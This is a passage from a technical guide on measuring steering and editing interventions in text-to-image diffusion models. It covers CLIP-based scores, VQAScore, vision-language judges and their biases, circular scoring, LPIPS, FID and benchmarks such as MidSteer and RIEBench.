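Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, used this to measure how well a caption fits an image:

CLIP-S = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

The observed cosines ran from about 0 to 0.4, and the factor of 2.5 only stretches them to roughly 0 to 1. Typical scores are around 0.75 in papers that apply the factor and 0.3 in papers that don't, as *Faster Diffusion* (2023) points out. The code in Hugging Face's guide multiplies by 100 instead and gives scores around 35. Scores also aren't comparable across different versions of CLIP or with later models of the same kind, such as SigLIP 2.

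Hessel and colleagues tested the score on pairs of captions. When one caption was right for the image and the other was wrong, CLIP gave the higher score to the one people preferred 99.3% of the time. When the captions differed only by a changed noun, such as "motorcycle" to "bicycle", the true caption scored higher 87.2% of the time. When both captions were correct, the one people preferred scored higher only 56.5% of the time, little better than guessing. So CLIP is good at telling whether the right things are in a picture but poor at finer distinctions. The version they used also takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, so a small hat in a large street scene may be reduced to a few pixels.

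Small samples make the score look more informative than it is. Hugging Face's guide compares two versions of Stable Diffusion on six prompts with one image each. Version 1.4 scores 34.9 and version 1.5 scores 36.2. But the guide also runs version 1.4 on the same prompts with different noise and gets 35.7, so noise alone can produce a gap more than half as large as the one between versions. The code also doesn't reset the random generator between the two models, so their images are generated from different noise. The guide does warn that six prompts are too few.

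### Two images and two captions

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, used CLIP to check whether steering had worked. They trained an SAE on the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and amplified one feature at a time while the model generated images. To label each feature, they had a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input) compare a few pictures made with and without it and return keywords, such as "elderly" or "neon". They then measured the average cosine over 100 pairs of a prompt and a keyword:

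| Image | Text | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | Original prompt | 0.264 |
| Steered | Original prompt | 0.216 |
| Steered | Original prompt plus keyword | 0.228 |

The steered images score 0.012 higher against the prompt with the keyword than against the prompt without it, and chance is very unlikely to explain the difference (p < 0.0001). But the table has no score for the unsteered images against the prompt with the keyword. If adding "neon" to a prompt also raised the score of images without any neon, the 0.012 difference would be weak evidence that the steering worked.

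Call the missing number x. Whether steering raised the match with the extended prompt depends on 0.228 − x, which is positive only if the keyword alone dragged the unsteered images down from 0.264 to below 0.228. That seems unlikely. Steering probably lowered the match even with a prompt that names the new property, because the pictures lost other things that the prompt describes. Whether the keyword helped the steered images more than the unsteered ones depends on

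(0.228 − 0.216) − (x − 0.264) = 0.276 − x

which is positive unless the keyword raised the unsteered images' score by 0.012 or more. So the features probably do what their labels suggest, at a considerable cost to the rest of the picture. One more row would have settled both points. Scoring the keyword by itself, without the rest of the prompt, would also have helped.

CLIP directional similarity uses all four combinations of image and caption. Let v₀ and v₁ be the vectors of the images before and after the intervention, and c₀ and c₁ the vectors of captions that describe them. The score is the cosine between the change in the images and the change in the captions:

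D = (v₁ − v₀) · (c₁ − c₀) / (‖v₁ − v₀‖ ‖c₁ − c₀‖)

If all four vectors have length 1, expanding the numerator gives the comparison above, the gain from the new caption on the new image minus its gain on the old one. A score of 1 means the image changed in exactly the same direction as the captions, and 0 means the two changes are unrelated.

In practice, scores are much closer to 0 than to 1. Hugging Face's guide reports an average of 0.080 for a model that edits photographs according to instructions, such as turning a group of islands into white marble. That number alone doesn't show whether the edits worked. A simple control is to shuffle the caption pairs among the image pairs and recompute the score. If the shuffled captions also score about 0.08, the original score reflects nothing specific to the edits.

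Dividing by the lengths also removes the size of the change, so a barely visible change in the right direction can score as high as a complete one. At very low steering strengths, the two images are nearly identical, and the direction of the tiny difference between them is mostly noise. It therefore makes sense to report the numerator on its own too.

Zero-shot classification compares one image with several competing captions, for example "a photo of an old person" and "a photo of a young person". With cosines s_old and s_young, the probability of "old" is

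p(old) = e^(k · s_old) / (e^(k · s_old) + e^(k · s_young))

where k is a scale learned in training, about 100 in the released CLIP models. A difference of 0.02 between the cosines gives a probability of 88%. Anything that lowers both cosines equally, such as a mild blur, cancels out. But, as with a fixed-class classifier, a picture with no person in it still counts as old or young unless the researcher adds a caption for that case.

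### What a difference of 0.01 is worth

*Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts* (Park, Ko and colleagues, 2025) reports CLIP scores and human preferences for the same images, so its results give some idea of what small differences in CLIP score mean. The researchers studied the 128 cross-attention heads of Stable Diffusion 1.4. For each of 34 concepts, such as colour, material and animals, they built a head relevance vector, a list of 128 numbers showing how strongly each head responds to the concept.

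To build the vectors, they generated 2,100 images. At each of the 50 denoising steps, they gave every head one word for each concept, such as "white" for colour, found the word that received the most attention, and added one to that concept's count for the head. They then used the vectors to improve Prompt-to-Prompt, a method that edits an image by reusing attention maps from the original. Their version amplifies the heads most relevant to the concept being edited. People compared its images with those of other methods, and the votes below are relative to 100 for the new version:

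| Method | CLIP, style | Votes, style | CLIP, weather | Votes, weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDEdit | 0.322 | 15.8 | 0.291 | 39.5 |
| Prompt-to-Prompt | 0.312 | 30.6 | 0.279 | 33.9 |
| Plug-and-Play | 0.329 | 41.9 | 0.305 | 35.0 |
| FPE | 0.324 | 25.7 | 0.296 | 35.5 |
| With head relevance vectors | 0.342 | 100 | 0.335 | 100 |

For style, a CLIP score lead of 0.014 over Plug-and-Play corresponds to 2.4 times as many votes. That lead is only 4.2%, but percentages mean little here because an unrelated picture doesn't score zero. CLIP ranks the other four methods differently from the voters. For weather, Plug-and-Play has the highest CLIP score of the four, but SDEdit has the most votes. Some disagreement is expected because the voters also considered whether the edit kept the essential details of the original.

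CLIP scores are easier to interpret when the experiment includes reference points for comparison. Another test by Park and colleagues is a good example. They disrupted the heads one after another by multiplying their attention maps by −2, starting with either the most or the least relevant to a concept. They then tracked the similarity between the images and the concept's word in the prompt, using 30 to 150 images per point. In one example, a copper object stopped looking like copper after they had disrupted the 11 most relevant heads. When they started with the least relevant heads, it still looked like copper until they had disrupted 71. Both curves start from the same images, with no heads disrupted, and finish at the same point, with all 128 disrupted. The gap between the curves is therefore easy to judge against the total fall in similarity, even without knowing how much a difference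 of 0.01 matters.

For steering, the unedited image can mark one end of the scale and a target image the other. To make the target, the researcher adds the property to the prompt and generates again from the same noise. The effect is then a fraction of what the prompt achieves:

F = (mean score of steered images − mean score of unedited images) / (mean score of targets − mean score of unedited images)

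If the unedited images average 0.20, the steered ones 0.23 and the targets 0.26, then F is 0.5. By this measure, the best single features in Xu and colleagues' steering benchmark achieved 87% of the effect of rewriting the prompt. F can exceed 1. It is meaningless if the model ignores the added words, so evaluators should check that the targets show the property. Averaging the scores before dividing is safer than averaging the fractions for single images, because a few pairs with almost no difference between the target and original scores can dominate the average of the fractions.

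Zeng and colleagues, who steered images with directions found in text, built a similar scale from image distances. For every prompt, they took the unsteered image and had an editing model push it towards each end of the concept, such as a younger and an older version of the same person. They then computed

pole score = 100 × d(I, R⁻) / (d(I, R⁺) + d(I, R⁻))

where R⁺ and R⁻ are the two edited references and d is a distance from DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgements of similarity. An image halfway between the references scores 50. The score rose with steering strength for most concepts in one of the three models, UniAR, and stayed at 50 for left against right, which the steering had failed to change. In another model, Liquid, images for size and depth scored above 50 at every strength, without moving. A researcher who looked only at the steered images would have mistaken that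 offset for an effect.

### Word order, counting and relations

CLIP often treats a caption as a bag of words, so "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" receive similar scores. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) measured this weakness on Winoground, a test in which two captions use the same words in a different order and each fits only one of two images. CLIP picked the right caption for both images in 27.8% of cases and the right image for both captions in 11.5%. Guessing gives 25% on either measure, and people picked the right image for both captions in 88.5% of cases.

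The 11.5% figure is more relevant because measuring an intervention means comparing two images against one text. A scorer that ignored word order would get 0%, since it would give the same image the higher score for both captions and be wrong about one of them.

This matters because generators often make such mistakes. In *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (Jeong, Uselis et al., 2025), three people checked images from several versions of Stable Diffusion. Version 1.5 got 105 of 396 images right when the prompt named two objects, but only 6 of 400 when the prompt also specified their positions, such as a parking meter to the left of a teddy bear. A scorer that checks only whether a parking meter and a teddy bear are present would miss a large share of those failures.

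CLIP is also weak at counting, so if an intervention is meant to turn two dogs into three, an object detector is a better choice.

The score for a whole prompt can also fail to reveal a missing object. When Park and colleagues tested prompts such as "a cat and a dog", they split each prompt at "and", scored the image against each half, and reported the lower score, so an image with a well-drawn cat but no dog scores badly. By this measure, Attend-and-Excite, from the earlier detector experiments, raised Stable Diffusion's score from 0.161 to 0.202, and adding head relevance vectors raised it to 0.208. They also had a captioning model describe each image and compared the description with the prompt, which gave the same ranking.

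### Asking a question about the image

Lin and colleagues proposed an alternative, VQAScore, which turns the text into a question for a vision-language model: "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no." The score is the probability that the model gives to the answer "Yes":

VQAScore(image, text) = P("Yes" | image, question)

On Winoground and a similar test, this method scored two to five times as high as CLIP and similar baselines. Many open vision-language models process the image before the question, so the question can't influence how they encode the image. Lin and colleagues trained a model in which the image and the question influence how each other is encoded, and it scored even higher.

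To measure an intervention's effect on a property, the researcher asks about that property alone for both images in a pair and takes the difference. Asking whether the picture shows "an old man in a grey coat feeding pigeons" mixes the man's age with the coat and the pigeons. If the unsteered image already gets a probability of 0.97, the probability can rise by at most 0.03. Log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), spread out the ends of the scale, so a rise from 0.97 to 0.99 counts for about as much as a rise from 0.50 to 0.75.

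Some earlier methods had a language model break the prompt into several simple questions and counted the correct answers. Unlike a single probability, this also shows which part of the prompt the image failed to match. But these methods can fail on complicated prompts. For a prompt about someone talking happily on the phone while another person sits angrily, one method produced the question "is the someone happy?".

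VQAScore needs access to the probabilities, which not every commercial model provides. The usual substitute is to ask the model for a grade, and the results depend on the grades offered. Zeng and colleagues first asked for a numerical score for visible damage, but the model gave nearly every image a 1. They got more useful results with the words "intact", "partly broken" and "broken", which they then converted to 2, 1 and 0.

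### Judges that see both images

A vision-language model can also take both images at once and compare them. Zeng and colleagues used Gemini 3.7 Flash for the blind comparisons behind the concept rate described earlier. They first showed it ten example pairs with answers that human reviewers had agreed on. They told it to choose an image only if the difference was obvious at a glance, and to ignore quality. A mangled face that is clearly happy therefore counts as a success, so they needed the separate score for damage.

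Directions found in text steered images about as well as directions found in images. In UniAR, with steering in the middle layers, the text directions had on average 84% of the effect of the image directions, measured by the area under the curve of concept rate against steering strength. In the other two models, the averages over all layer ranges were 110% and 120%, but mainly because the image directions were weak there. These ratios therefore need to be reported with the image directions' own areas, which in the middle layers were only 0.44 and 0.43 in those two models, compared with 0.83 in UniAR.

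Damage was modest over much of the range of steering strengths. At 60% of the maximum strength, the concept rate was above 90% of its peak, while the score for intact images was still about 90% of its unsteered level. The concept rate measures how often the steered image has more of the concept, but not how much more. The pole scores of the two weaker models moved by only a few points, so the typical change in those models was probably small even when the judge noticed it.

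A rubric, a set of written criteria, can keep the different effects of an intervention apart. The one below, for a direction meant to make people look older, borrows its quality question from Zeng and colleagues:

| Criterion | Images shown | Question | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target property | Both, in random order | In which image does the person look older, and is the difference slight or clear? | 2 clear, 1 slight, 0 none; negative if the unsteered person looks older |
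| Preserved content | Both, in random order | Apart from age, which of these differ: identity, pose, clothing, background? | 2 none, 1 one of them, 0 more than one |
| Image quality | One at a time, without the prompt | Is the image intact, partly broken or broken? | 2, 1 or 0 |

It's best to ask each question in a separate call, so that an impressive change of age doesn't affect the answer about the background. The scores shouldn't be added up. A common scheme rates instruction following, quality and preserved detail from 1 to 10 each, and a method that returned every picture unchanged could score 1 + 10 + 10 = 21 out of 30.

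### How far to trust the judges

Model judges agree with people fairly well on average, but agreement varies widely between tasks. *ACE-LoRA* (2026) compares a model judge with human experts on 90 edited images, 15 for each of six editing tasks. The judge and the experts agreed on which of two images was better in 82% of pairs for following the instruction, 85% for naturalness and 83% overall, where guessing would give 50%. On individual tasks, agreement ranged from 67% to 98% for following the instruction and from 56% to 97% for naturalness. These figures are rough, with only 15 images per task, but the 83% average clearly doesn't guarantee similar agreement on any particular kind of edit.

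Zeng and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.62 between their judge and the majority of three reviewers. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. They calculated it from 320 pairs, half of them images and half texts, so agreement on images alone could be noticeably better or worse.

*Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (October 2026) is the most thorough recent test of such judges. Huang, Song and Chen took 1,196 edited images and changed things that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as the order of the candidates, the wording around them, or whether the picture had a small sticker in it. They tested five judges, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

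The order of the candidates had the largest effect. For one judge, Qwen3.5-Plus, swapping the two candidates reversed 60.9% of the verdicts, while repeating the same question reversed 10.5%. Randomising the order, as Zeng and colleagues did, stops this from favouring either side, but the verdicts that depend on position are still random, which makes a real effect look weaker. The alternative is to ask in both orders and keep only the verdicts that agree, but this doubles the number of questions and, with Qwen3.5-Plus, would discard more than half of the pairs.

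Prompts can also sway the judges. Telling them that most other evaluators liked an edit raised every judge's ratings on all three criteria. When this invented majority favoured the candidate that people had rejected, every judge agreed less with people. Researchers may well mention in the prompt which image was steered or what the steering was supposed to do. These details could also sway the judges, so it is safer to leave both out.

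The sticker results are harder to interpret. A sticker covering at most 4% of the frame changed the ratings more than any change to the whole image, such as brightness or saturation. Huang and colleagues count this as bias because the sticker leaves the requested edit intact, which human annotators broadly confirmed. But one of the three ratings is for preserving detail, and it is arguably correct to lower that rating when a sticker has appeared. The order and majority results don't have this problem.

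Ratings from 1 to 10 also vary when a judge sees the same image again. When Huang and colleagues resubmitted images, Gemini 3.5 Flash changed its ratings by about 1.3 to 1.5 points on average, GPT-5.5 by about 1, and the two open-weight judges by only 0.2 to 0.3. If a single image's rating changes by one point after an intervention, the intervention may have had no effect. But Gemini was also the most stable of the five judges when the order of the images in a pair was swapped, so the best judge depends on whether the experiment uses ratings or comparisons. Newer models may behave differently, which is easy to check by rerunning the judge on a few hundred pairs, once unchanged and once swapped.

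### Circular scoring

Every scorer in this section is much less informative if it was also used to make or select the images. The clearest example is an editing method that adjusts each image to raise its CLIP score and then reports that score. Using a judge to choose the best of many images, layers or strengths, and then reporting the same judge's score, causes the same problem to a lesser degree. In both cases, the higher score reflects quirks of the scorer as well as real improvements.

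The generator can also share CLIP's weaknesses. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use CLIP's text encoder to process prompts, and Hugging Face's guide uses the same version of CLIP to measure directional similarity. Olson and colleagues steered this encoder and then scored the images with CLIP. If CLIP fails to distinguish two descriptions, the generator may generate the wrong one and the scorer may still give the image a high score. Park and colleagues scored with a separately trained version of CLIP, which helps, but models trained in the same way tend to share weaknesses such as insensitivity to word order.

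Jeong and colleagues measured how much better diffusion models classify their own images than images from other models. To use a diffusion model as a classifier, one adds noise to an image and checks which caption helps the model predict that noise best. The models did this well on their own images. On images from other versions of Stable Diffusion, accuracy dropped on every kind of task, by as much as 38 points for Stable Diffusion 3 on captions with two objects. The models did better on images that people had approved than on the full set, so they weren't simply recognising the prompt behind each image. Even so, a generator's score for its own images is likely to be too favourable.

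The best remedy is a second scorer that was trained differently and played no part in making or selecting the images. If a method gains a lot on the scorer that guided it and nothing on the other, the gain is probably not real. If both scorers might share the flaw being tested, human raters are needed. In one experiment, Park and colleagues tested ambiguous words, such as "lavender" used as a colour, which Stable Diffusion tends to draw as a plant. They suspected that CLIP's text encoder contributed to the problem, so a CLIP score could have been high for images of the plant. According to human raters, head relevance vectors cut the share of misread prompts from 63.0% to 15.9%, across ten cases with ten seeds each.

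## Measuring unintended changes

An intervention can score well on its target by replacing the whole picture. Suppose a steering direction is meant to turn a woman's dress red. At one strength it recolours the dress. At a higher strength the model draws a different woman in a red dress on a different street, and an image-text model may score that picture just as highly. An intervention too weak to change anything fails on its target but preserves the rest of the picture perfectly.

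Evaluating an intervention therefore takes at least two numbers, one for the target effect and one for the side effects. Running the intervention at several strengths and plotting the target effect against the side effects gives a trade-off curve. A method whose curve lies above another's achieves more of the target effect for the same amount of side effects. Comparing the methods' highest target scores doesn't show this, because most methods can score higher by changing more of the image.

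Unintended changes are harder to measure than the intended one, because nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong. Researchers therefore usually compute a general-purpose distance between images generated with and without the intervention.

### LPIPS

The simplest distance is the average squared difference between pixels, but it matches human perception badly. Shifting a picture of a brick wall by two pixels changes nearly every pixel, and most people wouldn't notice. LPIPS, which Richard Zhang, Isola and colleagues introduced in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), compares the activations of a recognition network instead:

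1. Run both images through the network, usually AlexNet or VGG, and keep the activations of several layers.
2. At every location in each layer, scale the vector of activations to length 1.
3. Subtract one image's vectors from the other's, and multiply each channel by a fixed weight.
4. Square the results, add up the channels, average over the locations and add up the layers.

As a formula, this is

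d(I, I₀) = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σₚ ‖ wₗ ⊙ (aₗₚ(I) − aₗₚ(I₀)) ‖²

where aₗₚ is the scaled activation vector at location p of layer l, Nₗ is the number of locations in that layer, wₗ holds the channel weights, and ⊙ multiplies channel by channel. The weights come from human judgements. People saw an image patch with two distorted versions of it and chose the version closer to the original, and training adjusted the weights to predict their choices. Identical images have a distance of 0. Distances from AlexNet and VGG aren't comparable with each other.

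LPIPS is never negative, so changes in different images can't cancel out as they can in an average of paired differences. But LPIPS averages over locations, which hides local damage. If an intervention ruins a face that covers 2% of the picture, and the local distance there is 0.6, the face adds only 0.012 to the total. A barely visible change in grain across the whole picture, with a local distance of 0.05, adds about four times as much. Most implementations can return the map of local distances before averaging, and the highest values in that map are worth reporting too.

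A single LPIPS value is also hard to interpret without a baseline. One baseline is the distance between the original images and images generated from the same prompts with fresh noise and no intervention. If steered images are just as far from the originals, the intervention has preserved only what the prompt determines.

### Leaving out the edited region

LPIPS over the whole image counts the intended change along with the rest. A dress that turns from green to red has to raise the distance, and a large dress raises it more than a small one. When the edit has a definite location, researchers can mask that location and average only over the rest:

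d_out = Σₚ (1 − Mₚ) · Dₚ / Σₚ (1 − Mₚ)

Here Dₚ is the local LPIPS distance at pixel p, and Mₚ is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside. In their steering benchmark, Xu and colleagues widen the target object's outline in the unsteered image by 12 pixels and average the AlexNet LPIPS distances over all pixels outside it.

The margin is there because a mask's edge is never exact, but it can't separate the two regions completely. A location in AlexNet's deepest convolutional layer responds to an area more than 150 pixels wide, so the dress's new colour will still affect the distances measured around it.

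A more serious problem arises when the edit changes the object's shape. One edit in the benchmark opens a closed umbrella. The mask extends only 12 pixels beyond the closed umbrella, about 1% of the image width, so most of a correctly opened umbrella counts as damage to the background. Masking the object in both the original and edited images, and excluding both masked areas, would avoid this. Legitimate consequences of an edit, such as the reflection of a red dress in a wet street, would still count as damage.

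d_out also misses any side effects inside the mask. If an edit meant to turn a dress red also removes its sleeves, d_out may not change. A judge model can assess the region inside the mask separately, as in the rubric for ageing a face. A change of weather or artistic style affects the whole image, which leaves no outside region to measure. Whole-image LPIPS has to be used instead, preferably alongside the LPIPS of an image made by rewriting the prompt.

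### Comparing whole sets with FID

LPIPS compares one picture with another, so it can't show that a steered model has begun to draw nearly the same dress every time. Fréchet inception distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares sets of images. An image-recognition network called Inception turns each picture into 2,048 numbers. For each set, the researcher computes the mean μ of these vectors and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. Then

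FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. This is the squared Fréchet distance between two normal distributions with those means and covariances. If Inception gave just one number per picture, with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the formula would reduce to (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)². FID therefore rises when the typical picture changes, and also when the variety of pictures grows or shrinks.

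FID does not depend on which seed produced which picture. If an intervention only shuffled the same pictures among the seeds, the LPIPS distance for every seed could be large while FID stayed at exactly zero.

The meaning of an FID score depends on which images the generated ones are compared with. A low FID against real photographs means that the generated images resemble photographs, while a low FID against the unedited model's own images means that the intervention changed little. An intervention can lower one score and raise the other. When Bau and colleagues switched off the units that caused glitches in a GAN's images, for example, FID against real photographs fell sharply. FID against the unedited outputs would have risen from zero, so the repair would have looked harmful in a table that marked lower values as better.

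FID also depends on the number of images. The covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and estimates from a finite sample make two sets look further apart than they are. For two independent sets of n images from the same model, errors in the means alone add 2V/n to FID on average, where V is the total variance of the features. This error is 62.5 times as large with 800 images as with 50,000, and errors in the covariances add more. FID values from samples of different sizes are therefore not comparable.

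With shared noise, the bias also depends on the strength of the intervention. If the intervention does nothing, the two sets are identical and FID is zero, however few images there are. If it changes every image but leaves the overall distribution the same, the edited set is like a fresh sample and FID has its full bias. A small-sample FID against unedited images therefore reflects both changes in the overall distribution and changes to individual images. Computing FID between two unedited batches of the same size from different seeds shows how much is bias.

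Several newer distances address these weaknesses. Kernel inception distance, from *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018), keeps the Inception features but drops the assumption of normal distributions. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares pictures two at a time with a similarity function k:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where x and x′ come from one set and y and y′ from the other. If the images within each set resemble each other more than they resemble the other set, the result is positive. The standard estimate has no bias for independent sets. With shared noise it comes out slightly too low, because each picture also meets its own near-copy in the last term, and the remedy is to leave those pairs out.

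*Rethinking FID* (2023) proposes the same kind of comparison on CLIP embeddings, which requires far fewer images than FID. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) found that none of the common metrics agreed strongly with human judgements of realism, and recommended replacing Inception with DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled images. For interventions on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and other models that encode prompts with CLIP, DINOv2 is also unrelated to the generator, which is a further advantage. The choice of reference set matters as much for these distances as for FID.

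### MidSteer: distance from the unedited model

*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov et al., 2026) measures how much steering disturbs a model using FID against unedited outputs. The task is to replace one concept with another, such as horses with motorcycles, and leave everything else unchanged.

A common way to do this takes a unit direction s that separates the two concepts and subtracts a multiple of the activation's component along it:

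h′ = h − β⟨h, s⟩s

With β = 1, the component disappears. With β = 2, it changes sign, so the activation becomes its mirror image. A mirror works both ways, however, and this rule also turns motorcycles into horses. LEACE-Switch, one of two new methods in the paper, corrects the reflection for correlations among the activations but keeps the symmetry. MidSteer, the other, looks for the linear map A and shift b that change the activations least,

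minimise E‖AX + b − X‖² subject to Cov(AX + b, Z₁) = Cov(X, Z₂)

where X is the activation, and Z₁ and Z₂ mark whether an example contains the source concept or the replacement. After the map, activations vary with "horse" in the way that they used to vary with "motorcycle", and the formula makes no demand about what happens to motorcycles. The method minimises disturbance to the activations, which need not minimise disturbance to the picture, so the images still need measuring.

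Gaintseva and colleagues generated 800 images per concept, using 80 prompt templates with ten seeds each, and also tested four concepts that the switch should not affect. The results below are for SDXL, a multi-step diffusion model. The match is a CLIP score. Ordinary horse pictures score 49.1 against "motorcycle", so a score near 50 means no match.

| | Horse prompts, match with "motorcycle" | Motorcycle prompts, match with "motorcycle" | FID, motorcycle | FID, cow | FID, pig | FID, dog | FID, legislator |
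|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 49.1 | 70.7 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Reflection | 69.5 | 52.9 | 212.4 | 42.7 | 18.9 | 28.6 | 24.6 |
| LEACE-Switch | 68.8 | 53.3 | 207.6 | 25.2 | 12.6 | 20.8 | 28.2 |
| MidSteer | 68.7 | 70.7 | 12.7 | 23.9 | 12.4 | 20.7 | 27.2 |

The three methods turn horses into motorcycles almost equally well. But when the prompt asks for a motorcycle, two of them destroy the concept they were supposed to introduce.

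CLIP scores for the unrelated concepts stayed almost the same after steering. Pictures for pig prompts matched "pig" at 71.8 before steering and between 71.7 and 71.9 after it with every method, so they still contain pigs. But the reflection seems to have changed the pictures more than MidSteer did, since its FID was 18.9 compared with 12.4 for MidSteer. A CLIP score against the subject's name is therefore a poor test of preservation.

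Legislators have less in common with horses than pigs do, yet two of the three methods changed pictures of legislators more than twice as much as pictures of pigs. The plain reflection did best on legislators. Pictures of legislators may vary more than pictures of pigs, which would raise the part of FID that comes from sampling. With 800 images and 2,048 features, that part could be a large share of all the smaller numbers in the table. Comparing two unedited batches for each concept would show which of those numbers are larger than sampling alone would produce.

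The paper also switches violence for peace in SDXL, at several strengths:

| | β | Violence | Peace | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | – | 99.6 | 71.8 | 0.0 |
| Reflection | 3 | 42.2 | 74.5 | 93.6 |
| Reflection | 5 | 20.8 | 96.5 | 122.2 |
| LEACE-Switch | 3 | 76.0 | 33.2 | 88.9 |
| LEACE-Switch | 5 | 28.2 | 54.5 | 121.6 |
| MidSteer | 3 | 12.5 | 90.5 | 101.5 |
| MidSteer | 5 | 6.0 | 94.0 | 134.6 |

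Comparing the methods at the same β would be a mistake, because β = 2 makes a full switch in two of them and β = 1 does in MidSteer. At β = 5, MidSteer has the highest FID of all. But at β = 3 it removes more violence than either other method does at β = 5, with a lower FID. In that comparison it beats LEACE-Switch on all three scores, though it scores six points lower than the reflection on peace. Comparing points on the trade-off curves therefore gives good evidence for MidSteer. The paper slightly overstates the result when it credits MidSteer with the strongest peace score, since the reflection reached 96.5 in its table.

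Whether a high FID is bad depends on the prompts. If the prompt asks for a battle, a successful switch has to change the picture drastically, and a low FID would mean the violence was still there. A forest prompt has no violence to remove, so any change is a side effect. For concrete objects, Gaintseva and colleagues draw their trade-off curves using FID on unrelated concepts only, a practice worth copying.

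### RIEBench: features moved from one picture to another

RIEBench, the benchmark by Surkov and colleagues, uses pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same sentence with a bunny. The experiment moves features from one generation into the other:

1. Generate a picture from each prompt with the same noise, and record the activations in four blocks of SDXL Turbo.
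2. Use a segmentation model to mask the pig in one picture and the bunny in the other.
3. Rank the SAE features by how much more active they are in the edit prompt's mask than in the original prompt's mask.
4. Run the original prompt again. Inside the masks, subtract the original values of the top-ranked features and add the values from the other run.
5. Measure the rise in CLIP similarity with the edit prompt, and the LPIPS distance from the original picture.

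The ranking score for feature i is

γᵢ = sᵢ(edit) / Σⱼ sⱼ(edit) − sᵢ(original) / Σⱼ sⱼ(original)

where s is a feature's average activation over the mask and the denoising steps. It has the same form as the score that SAeUron uses to choose features for erasure. Repeating the last two steps with more features, or at a higher strength, traces out a curve of CLIP gain against LPIPS.

For comparison, they also moved individual neurons, ranked in a similar way, and tried plain steering, which moves the entire average activation. The prompts came from an existing editing benchmark. They looked at the pictures for the first 50 pairs in each of nine categories and kept the 296 pairs, out of 450, for which both pictures showed what they should and the masks fitted.

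| Edit | Examples | Highest CLIP gain for the same LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Change object | 36 | Neurons, at higher LPIPS |
| Add object | 27 | No clear difference |
| Delete object | 43 | No clear difference |
| Change content | 21 | SAE features and steering |
| Change pose | 20 | No method worked well |
| Change colour | 30 | SAE features and steering |
| Change material | 26 | SAE features and steering |
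| Change background | 46 | No clear difference |
| Change style | 47 | SAE features and steering |

Surkov and colleagues summarise this as no significant difference in most categories, but they list exceptions in five of the nine. Their summary fits the comparison between SAE features and plain steering much better, since the paper names no category in which either clearly beat the other. Neurons differ from the other two methods, usually by doing worse. With 20 to 47 examples per category, the benchmark could easily miss a moderate difference.

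The paper claims that SAE features have an advantage over neurons because far fewer are needed. The SAE curves use between 40 and 640 features, while the neuron curves use between 12,800 and 204,800 neurons, the upper figure being all 51,200 neurons in each of the four blocks. The ratio of 320 to 1 at both ends is impressive but partly results from the design. These SAEs allow at most 160 active features per location in each block, or 640 across the four, whereas most neurons have some activity everywhere. Plain steering does about as well with only one vector per block at each step. The small number of features is useful mainly because a person can inspect each of 40 features and work out what it does, which isn't practical for 12,800 neurons.

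Every method failed at pose edits because of how the benchmark inserts features. It averages a feature's value over the whole mask before inserting it, so every location inside the mask gets the same change. That may be enough to turn fur into metal, but raising a dog's paw requires different changes in different places. The result therefore doesn't show that SDXL Turbo's features lack information about pose. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026) also tests on RIEBench, but its features add a different vector at each position, which removes one obstacle to pose edits.

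RIEBench computes LPIPS over the whole image, so the distance includes the intended change from pig to bunny. The ideal distance is therefore above zero, but the plot doesn't show its value. The benchmark already generates the two images needed to find it. The original and the image from the edit prompt share the same noise, so the LPIPS between them measures how much change the prompt itself causes. The masks could also be used to measure changes in the background separately.

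A companion plot for FLUX Schnell, a diffusion transformer, leaves out every setting that failed to raise CLIP similarity, which excludes neurons entirely. The plot is easier to read as a result, but it doesn't show how often each method fails.

### A strong block that the benchmark seldom chose

Surkov and colleagues also counted how many of the selected features came from each block. They were surprised that few came from down.2.1 in any category, because its features had produced some of the most striking changes in their interactive app and users of the model already called it the "composition" block. Switching it off entirely changed the pictures by an LPIPS of 0.512, nearly as much as the 0.521 for up.0.1, the "style" block, whose features were selected often.

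The way the benchmark selects features probably explains most of the discrepancy. The two runs in a pair start from the same noise and their prompts differ in a word or two, so the two pictures tend to share their composition. A feature that places a large animal in the centre of the frame is about equally active in both runs, so the subtraction in γ cancels it and the feature ranks low, however important it is to the picture. If the prompt pairs had differed in framing or camera angle, the benchmark might well have selected down.2.1 most often.

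Counting selected features also doesn't measure their effect. The score γ comes from activations alone, before any image is edited, and ten features from one block may change the image less than a single feature from another. The paper nevertheless infers from these counts that a fourth block, mid.0, has little causal impact. That may be true, since interventions on mid.0 had subtle effects in the app, but the counts are weak evidence for it. Transferring the features of one block at a time, and plotting CLIP gain against LPIPS for each, would measure the effect directly.

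The two kinds of evidence can differ widely. In their conference slides, Surkov and colleagues describe the role of down.2.1 as changing style and adding objects, but in the benchmark's counts, up.0.1 dominates style changes and up.0.0 dominates the addition of objects.

### D-Scope: 1,000 edits with a measured background

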